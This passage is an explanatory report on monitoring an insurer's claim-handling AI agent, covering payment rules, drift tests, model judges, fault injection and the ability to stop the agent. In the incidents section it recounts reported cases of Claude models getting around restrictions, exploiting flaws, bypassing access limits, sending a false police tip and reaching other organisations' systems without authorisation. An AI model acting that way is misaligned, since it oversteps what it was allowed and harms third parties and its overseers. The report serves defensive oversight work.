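The checker compares the records from before the run with those from after it. Call the changes *C*. From sources other than the agent, software or a clerk lists the changes that the run must make, *R*, and all the changes that it may make, *A*. The run passes if:

$$R \subseteq C \subseteq A$$

This means that every required change happened and no unpermitted change did. For the cellar claim, *R* contains one payment of €2,000 to account 881 and the closing of the claim. *A* also contains letters to this customer and notes in the claim file. The payment to account 207 breaks both conditions, because the required payment is missing and the actual one was not permitted. An edit to another customer's file would also break the condition on *A*, but someone looking only at this claim would not see it.

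The checking software has to take the account number from the independent source, because if it used the agent's memory, the wrong payment would pass. Software can check account numbers, totals and duplicates on every claim, but a person has to judge whether the policy covers the damage, so senior clerks still have to settle a sample of claims again.

Clerks and other systems change the same records as the agent, so the insurer has to label each change with the run that caused it. It should also repeat the check after a few days, because a bank may return a payment after the agent has closed the claim.

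Monitoring a run requires the execution records, even when the agent reports success. *CoLFA* (2026), a method for finding the cause of failures in groups of agents, extracts the system's statement about its final outcome and checks it against these records. A simple version of this check would still miss a payment to the wrong account if the agent's message about the payment was true.

### Testing the order of actions

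Software can turn a rule about order into a state machine. It stores one current state for each claim, and each event either moves the claim to another state or raises an alarm. In MI9, a rule can specify the type of event, the order of events and a time limit. In one example, a bank transfer puts the machine in a "pending approval" state, and a manager must approve within 60 seconds. The insurer needs the approval to come first, because a payment may be impossible to recall 60 seconds later. Its rule for payments above €1,000 could look like this:

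| Current state | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved | A clerk approves an amount and an account | Approved |
| Not approved | The agent tries to pay | Block the payment |
| Approved | The amount or the account changes | Not approved |
| Approved | The agent pays that amount to that account | Paid |
| Paid | The agent tries to pay again | Block until a clerk approves a further payment |

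In the cellar claim, the second invoice changes the amount, so the claim goes back to "Not approved" and the software blocks step 7. When the agent asks for a new approval, the clerk also has to approve an account and gets a chance to notice the old account.

A rule that only required some approval before a payment would have let step 7 through. The rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can therefore compare arguments, for example to require that an agent has opened the same file it is now trying to read. *LEANGUARD* can allow a change only once, even if the agent tries again after an uncertain response. Without such a rule, the insurer's agent might pay twice because the bank's first confirmation was slow. The system also denies any action that no rule permits, so a forgotten rule leads to a delay rather than an unauthorised payment.

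Other rules depend on totals or timing. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up spending across tool calls to keep an agent within a budget. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests rules that allow or forbid an action depending on when earlier events happened, such as a rule that a device may be operated only twice in six hours. The insurer could similarly allow two payments to one account in a week and send any further ones to a clerk.

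These rules need very little computing. In MI9, the work for each event grows in proportion to the number of active rules, so checking 20 rules on a 50-step claim would take about 1,000 simple comparisons. Wang and colleagues usually keep each rule to fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit it. Rules this small seem to be enough for many purposes, since *Agentproof* (2026) could express all 15 practical policies in its evaluation as small state machines. Deciding what the rules should be is harder, and the insurer can start with one for each serious harm in its monitoring plan.

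MI9 keeps a separate state machine for each agent, so if two copies of the insurer's agent each paid the same claim once, neither machine would register a second payment. Keeping one machine for each claim solves this. A rule that waits for an approval can also raise a false alarm when events arrive late, although Wang and colleagues state that late events can only hide violations. If the record of a manager's approval arrives after the time limit, the machine will report a violation even though the manager approved in time. Before each payment, the insurer's software should therefore look up the approval in the system that stores it.

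Some systems check an agent's plan before it takes any action. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one called CaMeLoT, which converts the whole plan into a state machine and tests it against rules about the order of steps. This could catch a plan that has no approval step. But the agent in the cellar claim changed the amount only when a second invoice arrived, so a check of the original plan would have missed the problem.

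### Comparing runs with a reference

An agent can follow every rule and still behave differently from the version the insurer approved. MI9 checks for this by counting how often each type of event, tool and sequence occurs, with a separate baseline for each goal. As with the topics of letters, separate baselines keep a change in the mix of claims from looking like drift.

To compare the current shares $q_1$ to $q_k$ with the baseline shares $p_1$ to $p_k$, Wang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

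$$J = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

*J* is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no event types in common. Suppose that in storm claims the agent's tool calls at approval were 40% reading policies, 30% requesting documents, 20% editing records and 10% paying. This month, reading policies has fallen to 20% and requesting documents has risen to 50%, so *J* is about 0.04. Whether that is a lot depends on how much *J* varies between ordinary months. To find out, the insurer can repeatedly draw two random groups of approved runs, of the sizes it will later compare, and calculate *J* for each pair. It should draw whole runs rather than single steps, because the steps in a run depend on one another.

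For quantities such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every new run with every old one. If nothing has changed, the new run should be slower in about half the pairs. With 10 new runs and 40 old ones, there are 400 pairs. If the new run were slower in 300 of them, a difference that large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time.

MI9 adjusts its thresholds to past variation, which may help when a baseline is new. But if the agent changes slowly, its drifted runs enter the history and widen the threshold, so the insurer should also compare new runs with a fixed set of runs from approval. It should take the agent's goal from the claim type, which a clerk or a rule sets when the claim arrives, rather than from the agent's own description, because the goal determines which baseline applies.

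Wang and colleagues tested the whole MI9 framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. It detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% for a set-up based on the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry and 68.52% for one based on the commercial tool LangSmith. The test is weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in real use, because Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and logs and also scored the results. The other two set-ups did not receive the events about goals and memory, which probably explains part of the difference. The reported false-positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of alarms that were false, so it doesn't show how often a normal run would raise a false alarm.

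We can also learn little about drift from the scenarios, because none of the categories was gradual drift. The scenarios included 149 prompt injections, 148 attempts to extract a model's training data or similar information, and 362 with no attack, so the detection rate applies mainly to attacks.

Narayanan and Nagaraj compare the agent's written reasoning instead of its events. Their method has five steps:

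1. Collect reasoning from at least 500 runs of a high-risk agent, 200 of a medium-risk one or 50 of a low-risk one. People check at least a tenth of these by hand.
2. Use a fixed embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and average the lists to get a reference, *g*.
3. Average the lists for the 100 most recent runs in the same way to get *p*.
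4. Calculate the distance between the two averages. It is 0 if they point in the same direction:

$$D = 1 - \frac{g \cdot p}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

5. Send the agent's recent reasoning to a person if *D* exceeds a threshold. Take the agent out of service if *D* exceeds one and a half times the threshold, or if the problem remains after a set number of days.

To find the threshold for a high-risk agent, they draw one group of 500 and one of 100 from the approved runs, with replacement, and calculate *D*. They repeat this 1,000 times and choose the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

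The sample sizes used to set the threshold have to match those in real use. When the team compares 500 approved runs with 100 others, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. If the team split the 500 approved runs into two halves and compared those, the variance would be proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. A threshold set from the halves is too strict for the noisier comparison in real use, which is why it raised so many false alarms in their simulation.

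With matching sizes, all ten unchanged agents in the simulation stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 of their thresholds, while all seven drifted agents exceeded theirs by a factor of 3.3 to 8.3. But the simulation used random lists of numbers instead of real reasoning, and the artificial drift was large. The results show that the calculation works on data that fit its assumptions, but not whether it would detect the kind of change a real agent undergoes.

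Averaging can also hide a serious problem. If 5 of the 100 recent runs switched to completely unrelated reasoning, *D* would rise by only about 0.0014, but the simulation's thresholds for high-risk agents were at least 0.020. Those five runs might be the ones in which the agent wrongly refused a claim. The insurer should therefore compare refusals, payments and requests for more documents separately, though it will take longer to collect 100 runs of each.

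A new model version also makes the reference useless, because the wording of the reasoning may change even if the decisions don't. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent until the team has built a new reference, with no exceptions for high-risk or medium-risk agents. If the agent handles 50 claims a day, collecting 500 runs takes ten days, so the insurer would need to have clerks settle claims or keep an old version in service in the meantime.

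Relying on what a model writes has a more general problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from tests at the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour, from its actions or its written reasoning, are weakening. The insurer can apply the same distance measure to a plain description of each run's tool calls, and use the written reasoning as a clue about where to look.

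### Having a model judge read the trace

A model judge can notice problems that nobody has written a rule for, such as an agent that asks a bereaved customer for the same certificate four times. In *CoLFA*, the judge's prompt contains the task, information about the outcome, an overview of the trace, the detailed records, the criteria and the answer format. The judge must assess each action using only the information available at that step, so that it doesn't blame the agent for missing a fact that emerged later. It then picks the earliest mistake that was decisive for the failure.

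*BLADE* (2026) compares several methods, including three simple ways for a judge to read a trace. The judge can read it all at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that seems to contain the error. For a trace with 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, reading everything at once takes 50,000 tokens. Going step by step takes up to 1.3 million if the judge rereads all the earlier steps each time. Halving takes about 100,000 tokens in six calls, but if the judge picks the wrong half at the start, it can't find the error later.

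Judges often name a symptom instead of the cause. *RecordRoute* (2026) gives an example where one agent repeats another's false statement, so the same error appears at two steps. In the cellar claim, a judge might blame the payment in step 7, although the wrong account number came from the note in step 3. An engineer who then fixed the payment tool would leave the note in memory, where it could affect the next claim.

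Recent tests show that it is hard to find the step where a run went wrong. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for this on 126 failed runs. The methods' first guesses were right in 5% to 45% of runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a judge based on GPT-4o examined 143 real traces of about 32 steps each. It came within two steps of the error in 18% of them and never picked the exact step. GPT-4o is an old model, and it received only each step's name, status and attributes, so a current model with the full text may do better.

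The labels in such tests are also uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that annotators may need substantial expertise to identify the decisive step, and that their labels are often ambiguous. In the cellar claim, one expert might say the decisive step was reading the old note, and another that it was failing to compare the note with the customer record.

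To raise an alarm, the insurer only needs to know whether a run failed, which should be easier. Zhao and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.85 on coding tasks but only 0.67 on simulated customer service, which is closer to the insurer's work. When the methods had to predict failure from part of the trace, the best average scores were 0.82 on coding and 0.65 on customer service.

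The insurer should therefore ask the judge specific questions about a run, such as "Which account did the agent pay, and at which step did it get the number?", because these can produce more reliable results than asking for a general verdict. Software can then check that the number appears at the step the judge names. The insurer should also test this judge regularly against human labels, as it does with the judge that scores the pipeline's drafts.

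### Which checks must run before an action

Later review is enough if the insurer can find a mistake and reverse it before it does lasting harm. If a bank lets the insurer cancel payments until six in the evening, a check at five would work, but one at midnight would be too late. MI9 also includes recovery among the factors that determine how strictly to contain an agent, rated on a scale from easily reversible to permanent.

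| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Save a note in the claim file | Yes, from earlier versions of the file | In a weekly sample |
| Ask the customer for documents | Mostly, though it wastes the customer's time | In a weekly sample |
| Change a customer's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Before that payment |
| Pay a claim | Rarely, once the money has left | Before the action |
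| Refuse a claim | On paper, but the customer may already have given up | Before the action |

According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the UK regulator's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how software can check an action before it happens. The software holds the tool call and works out what the records would look like if the call went ahead. If this projected state breaks a rule, the software discards the call and tells the agent why. Otherwise it lets the call through and updates its own record of the state. In the cellar claim, the projected state would show a payment to an account that isn't in the customer record, so the insurer can run part of its final-state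 check before the money leaves.

In the MI9 simulation, the framework detected nearly all violations but blocked only 58% of the attempts. For payments and refusals, the insurer should therefore measure the share of forbidden actions that its checks stopped as well as the share they detected. It should also plan for failures of the checking software, so that payments wait until it works again while requests for documents can continue.

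Exact rules are fast enough to run before every payment. A model judge may take longer, but a minute's delay hardly matters to a customer who has waited a week, so the insurer can also use a judge before large payments and refusals. It could also hold all payments until the next morning, which would give it a few hours to cancel a payment that it couldn't reverse once sent.

Some checks have to be much faster. AGENTSAFE, by Khan and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital that requires software to halt unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds, with 99.9% reliability. A written target like this makes the stop mechanism testable. The paper describes a plan to test its controls on 50 to 100 scenarios but reports no results. For the insurer, refusing access in the first place is safer, because the agent could read a short file in less than 200 milliseconds.

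Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues warn that shutting down a trading agent abruptly may leave its positions unprotected. If the insurer's agent stops after it has paid but before it has recorded the payment, the next run might pay again. MI9 therefore has four levels of response:

- Keep the agent running, with closer monitoring and human approval of high-risk decisions.
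- Let it finish its current task but not plan anything new.
- Remove some of its tools or make them read-only.
- Move it to an isolated environment where tools return realistic but harmless responses.

The insurer could let the agent finish recording a payment and then block new payments, but it should shut the agent down at once if the agent might be about to expose other customers' data.

### Rolling the agent out in stages

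Narayanan and Nagaraj describe five levels of autonomy, which can serve as stages of a rollout. At level 1 a person approves every action. At level 2 each action goes ahead after a set time unless someone intervenes. At level 3 a person reviews the logs every day, at level 4 a person handles only exceptions, and at level 5 nobody reviews individual actions.

The insurer can set the level separately for each type of action. It might start everything at level 1, then move requests for documents to level 3 after a few weeks, while keeping refusals at level 1. Level 2 suits payments only if someone is watching the alerts, because a payment goes through if nobody reads its alert.

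Moving up a level should depend on evidence rather than a date. If clerks have checked 300 payments and found no serious errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. That may be good enough for €200 payments but not for €5,000 payments. The 300 claims also contribute to the reference set for later comparisons.

During these early stages, the trace should record both what the agent proposed and what finally happened. If clerks correct one payment in ten before it goes out, the final records look almost perfect. A baseline from those records would hide the errors that will reach customers once the clerks stop checking, so the insurer should calculate the agent's error rate from its proposals.

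The insurer can also move the agent back a level after updating the model or adding a tool. Clerks could again approve every payment until the agent has handled enough claims to show that its error rate hasn't risen. This takes staff time, but it lets the agent keep working while the insurer collects new evidence.

### Limits that make an agent easier to monitor

The simplest fix for the wrong account in the cellar claim is to make the mistake impossible. The payment tool could accept only a claim number and an amount, and look up the account in the customer record. The agent then could not use the old account number in its memory, and no monitor would have to look for that error. The insurer would still have to control changes to the customer record, and the agent that makes payments should not be able to edit bank details.

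The insurer could also issue credentials for each run that open only the files for that claim and expire when the claim closes. An attempt to read any other file would fail and leave a clear entry in the log. MI9 also rechecks an agent's permissions when the agent's goal changes, and allows permissions that one agent passes to another to expire.

Removing unnecessary tools also helps, but it is hard to automate. Zhao and colleagues tested whether software could find excess permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. The best method, a model judge, scored 0.70 on F1 (the combined score used earlier for groundedness checkers), while flagging every permission scored 0.60. They also warn that a tool an agent didn't use in one run may be necessary in another. The insurer could list the tools the agent never used in its first 500 claims, then ask a senior clerk which of them a rare claim might need.

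Tight limits make more work for staff and longer waits for customers, because a clerk has to do whatever the agent can't, such as changing bank details. The insurer should record how often each limit stops a legitimate action and how long the customer then waits. If a limit causes many delays and the action is easy to undo, the insurer can relax the limit and check a sample of those actions afterwards.

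## How to judge whether the monitoring works

A year without alarms could mean that nothing went wrong, or that the monitoring can't detect what did. To find out which, the insurer has to know what share of faults its monitoring catches. It also has to know how quickly the monitoring catches them and whether anyone acts on the alarms. Published research is of little help here, so the insurer will have to run most of the tests itself.

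### What the published evidence covers

For their November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results from Google. They found 7,186 items, or 6,860 without duplicates. Two researchers screened these independently, first by title and abstract and then in full, and kept 60. They added another 34 from the references in those 60 and from later works that cited them.

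Of the resulting 94 sources, 16 report on practitioners' experience and 78 present a monitoring method or tool. The table shows what evidence those 78 offer. "Gray literature" is anything outside journals and conference proceedings, here mostly product websites and preprints.

| Evidence that the monitoring works | Academic publications | Gray literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
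| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Test in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

The totals look bad mainly because the review includes 39 product websites, which rarely publish tests. A third of the academic publications tested their method on a live system, compared with one of the 54 gray sources.

The evidence is weakest for generative systems. Of the 50 sources that cover them, 46 are gray literature, including 33 product websites. All the sources on how well agents carry out their tasks are also gray literature. Some vendors publish figures on how widely their tools are used, but these don't measure how many errors the tools catch. For example, Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored more than 10 billion model outputs.

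This gap doesn't show that monitoring fails. Companies may test it privately, and the review excluded methods with only benchmark or simulated results unless practitioners had developed or used them. Naveed and colleagues also didn't verify the sources' claims or grade their quality. Two researchers each extracted data from half the sources, so another team might classify a few of them differently.

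The gap means the insurer can't choose a tool from published results alone. It should ask each vendor what share of known faults the tool caught, on whose data, and with how many false alarms. It should then repeat the test on its own letters and claims.

Even a live test may measure the wrong thing. Naveed and colleagues distinguish direct evidence, such as a detection rate, from indirect evidence, such as better model performance after a monitor triggers a response. If the insurer installs a monitor in May and has fewer bad drafts in June, the monitor may have helped, or the supplier may have improved the model. Few of the evaluations measured effects on staff or business results.

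### What practitioners report

The 16 practitioner sources include seven surveys with 720 participants in total and eight interview studies with 126. Two studies used both methods. The participants were mostly engineers, operations staff and managers, in industries including finance, healthcare and government. They complained about false and badly prioritised alerts and still investigated many problems by hand.

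The difficulties mentioned most often in the 94 sources are finding which component caused a fault (31 sources) and gaps in skills or responsibilities (30 sources). Only ten sources offer any help with those gaps. These are counts of publications, so they don't show what share of organisations have each problem.

The surveys cover machine learning in general, and they report what people find difficult, not how many faults their monitoring catches. The survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* is closer to the insurer's situation, but it shows only that people often have a chance to notice an agent's errors and doesn't measure how often they do. User feedback, such as the clinicians' comments on Hyperscribe, has a similar limit because it doesn't show how many errors went unreported.

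### How long it took to find real incidents

Incident reports can at least show how much time passed between an event, its detection and the response. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four types of behaviour by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
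- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal.

The best-documented case began on 18 July 2026, when the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic discovered this more than two months later (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder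 website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the event.

The police had not known about the tip. They searched the website's records and found it marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's monitoring played no part in keeping the harm small.

Most of the delay came before detection. If Anthropic found the tip more than two months after 18 July, it then took at most 19 days to tell the police, so faster detection could have saved much more time than faster reporting. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models.

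Another incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

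The company still had the January transcripts, so it could find the incident roughly seven months later. A log that went back only six months, the minimum the EU AI Act sets for deployers of high-risk systems, would no longer have contained it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The false tip had already happened by then but, according to Mitchell's account, Anthropic had not yet discovered it. The company considers that kind of behaviour much less severe, so the two reports don't contradict each other. But a search that finds no new severe incidents can still miss other types of harm.

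In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models also reached real-world systems during safety testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Finding an incident later can't undo it, so Anthropic has also added a classifier that checks actions before they run. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, because that model was supposed to be using live websites.

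### What these incidents show about customer deployments

All of these incidents happened in testing or internal use, so they can't show how often agents misbehave for customers. In the four cybersecurity cases, the models had instructions to attack a target, and the testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

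The October cases are closer to ordinary work. They arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling, data collection and similar tasks, according to a Korean forum's summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but accepts that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

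The insurer's agent could easily face a similar situation. Suppose it needs a price from a repair firm whose website shows prices only after a customer places an order. The agent might place the order to get the price, and the firm would send someone to a house where nobody expects them.

The delays are probably more relevant to the insurer than the behaviour itself. Anthropic has far more experience of searching transcripts than most deployers, and it still took months. A deployer has the advantage that its customers may complain, but complaints are slow too. In 2025, a routing fault in Anthropic's service for customers lasted 30 days before the company released the first fix.

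At 50 claims a day, the insurer's agent would handle about 4,000 claims in 81 days. A fault that affected one claim in 100 would harm about 40 customers before anyone noticed. The insurer needs to measure how long it takes to notice a fault, and it can do so without waiting for a real incident. Someone who doesn't run the monitoring, such as an internal auditor, should do the assessment.

### Checking coverage against the inventory

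The assessor first checks the insurer's list of the AI systems it uses against other records, such as suppliers' invoices, access keys and staff expenses. A system missing from the list probably has no monitoring.

For each system, the assessor then compares the number of actions in the monitoring records with the number in an independent source. Suppose the bank's records show 1,040 claim payments last month, but the agent's traces contain only 1,012. The 28 missing payments may have come from clerks, or from a second copy of the agent that nobody connected to the monitoring. Until someone finds out, a low error rate on the 1,012 is weak evidence about all 1,040. Anthropic's first search had this kind of gap, since it didn't include the transcripts that contained the January incident.

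Next, the assessor asks which check would detect each harm in the monitoring plan, and in which part of the system. A plan based on one commercial tool will probably leave some layers of the system unchecked.

The assessor should also switch off one monitor in a test copy and see whether anyone notices. A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, so the system looks healthy. A daily count of the records each monitor has processed is an easy way to detect this failure.

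### Planting known faults

Naveed and colleagues recommend fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors and see whether the monitoring detects and explains them. Suppose the assessor plants 30 faults over a month and the monitoring catches all of them. It's tempting to conclude that it catches everything, but 30 is a small number. If the monitoring misses a share *m* of such faults, and each fault is an independent test, its chance of catching all 30 is $(1-m)^{30}$. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

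$$(1-m)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

So the monitoring could still miss almost one fault in ten. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of faults gives nearly the same answer, here 10%.

| Faults planted | Faults missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

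Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

The 10% applies only to faults like the ones the assessor planted. Thirty copies of the same duplicate invoice would test one rule 30 times. The assessor could instead plant six faults of each of five types:

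- a withdrawn policy clause
- a wrong excess
- a duplicate invoice
- a payment to an old bank account
- another customer's details in a letter

If the monitoring catches all 30 planted faults, it could still be missing up to 10% of faults overall, and up to 39% of any one type, because each type was tested only six times. The insurer should therefore plant more of the faults that would do the most harm.

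The faults also need to be realistic. A groundedness checker described earlier scored almost perfectly on errors that a model wrote on request, but much worse on naturally occurring ones. The best source of realistic faults is the insurer's own past mistakes, with the names and amounts changed.

Some tests should run on the live system, because a test copy shows only whether the software works, not whether people respond. The assessor can use invented customers, addresses that belong to the insurer, and a bank account that it controls. The system's owner should know about the test, but the clerks and engineers who handle alarms should not know the date, or they will pay more attention than usual.

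For every fault, the assessor records when it entered the system, when the alarm went off, when a person first looked at it, and when the harm stopped. The assessor should set a deadline for each type of fault beforehand. A wrong payment counts as caught in time only if the alarm comes before the money leaves. If the monitoring detects all 30 faults, but finds eight of them only in the weekly sample, after the letter or payment has gone out, it has caught 22 in time, or 73%. An average delay would obscure the eight late detections because the 22 quick alarms would lower it.

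The assessor should also mix in at least 30 correct letters and claims and count the false alarms. Even with no false alarms in 30 cases, the true rate could be as high as 10%, or 50 false alarms a day in a pipeline that drafts 500 letters a day. The insurer can get a better estimate by counting how many of its ordinary alarms turned out to be false.

Gradual faults need a different test. To check whether the alarm detects a rise in bad drafts from 2% to 4%, the assessor can take old drafts that people have already reviewed, draw thousands of random samples with 4% bad drafts, and run the alarm calculation on each. This gives the detection rate and the typical delay, and takes much less work than planting bad drafts for weeks to get a single result. However, it doesn't test whether anyone reads the alarm.

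### Replaying past incidents

The assessor can also run the current monitoring on stored records of earlier incidents and see when it would have raised an alarm. This is easier than replaying an old claim through the agent, because the recorded steps stay the same.

The monitor must receive only the information that existed at the time of the event it is checking. If a customer's bank details changed in March and a payment went wrong in April, the monitor can use the March record but not a complaint made in May.

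Good results on old incidents are partly circular, because staff often write rules in response to those same incidents. The assessor should therefore include incidents that the team didn't use to write the rules, such as those from other companies. For the insurer, the equivalent of the false tip to the police would be a trace in which the agent uses a permitted website to submit a form that no customer asked for. If no monitor flags the trace, the insurer has found a gap without harming anyone.

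### Following one alarm to its decision

Detecting a problem is useless if nobody acts on it, and Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools help much less with diagnosis and response than with detection. The assessor should pick a past alarm and reconstruct what happened. The choice should be random, because the team would probably offer an alarm that it handled well.

Suppose an insurer's monitoring software detected a problem with refused claims within minutes and emailed an alarm on Monday to an engineer who was on holiday. A colleague opened the email on Wednesday, and the team changed the agent's prompt on Thursday. Nobody reran the stored test questions or told the customers whose claims the agent had refused. The insurer needed a second recipient for the alarm and someone responsible for correcting past decisions; a faster detector would not have fixed either problem.

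The assessor should also start from a confirmed customer complaint and check whether any alarm matches it. If none does, the monitoring missed a real fault, which is more informative than missing a planted one.

### Confirming that someone can stop the system

If the monitoring plan names a person who can stop the agent, the assessor should watch that person do it. The best test is to ask that person's deputy, at a quiet time and with little notice, to stop all payments. The deputy may have no password, or may feel unable to act without calling a manager.

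An agent may finish the claims it is working on after someone presses the stop button, so the assessor times how long payments continue. If the agent was handling ten claims at once, the assessor checks all ten for payments that it made but didn't record. Clerks should then settle a few claims by hand to show that the fallback works too.

### How this compares with the US incident practices

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies note that it may also apply to deployers.

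| Assessor's procedure | Closest US practices |
|---|---|
| Check coverage | Monitor for unexpected activity |
| Plant known faults | Validate and secure monitors; test the controls before deployment |
| Replay past incidents | Run drills and simulations |
| Follow an alarm to its decision | Collect, retain and analyse evidence |
| Stop the system | Build ways to block or end an agent's activity quickly; shut down undesired activity |
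| No equivalent | Verify containment before restarting; coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The US practices focus on what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security. The insurer's agent would cause one if it paid €2,000 when a clerk had approved €1,400. A draft letter that quotes a withdrawn clause, or a payment sent to an old account by mistake, probably wouldn't count. The agencies also count an action as instructed if an attacker's hidden instructions caused it, so they would not treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident. An insurer that tested only for control incidents would therefore miss most of the harms in its plan.

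Unlike the assessor's procedure, the practices cover near-misses, which the agencies define as events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't. When the insurer's software blocks an unapproved payment, no customer loses money, so the team may not investigate. Recording these attempts would give the insurer more cases to learn from, and a sudden rise might show, before any harm occurs, that the agent has changed.

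The agencies also advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the organisations' security settings. The assessor could therefore leave an unnecessary permission in a test copy of the insurer's agent and see whether a monitor reports it when the agent uses that permission. If the agent never does, the assessor can add the forbidden action to a stored trace and test the monitor on that trace. The agencies would let AI systems carry out such attack tests only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

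Another recommendation is to give outsiders a way to report incidents, so that a repair firm that receives a strange order from the insurer's agent knows whom to call. This wouldn't have shortened the delay in Philadelphia, because the police hadn't noticed the tip, so outside reports can only supplement the insurer's own monitoring. The assessor can test the channel by asking someone at a repair firm to report an invented order and timing how long the report takes to reach the agent's owner.
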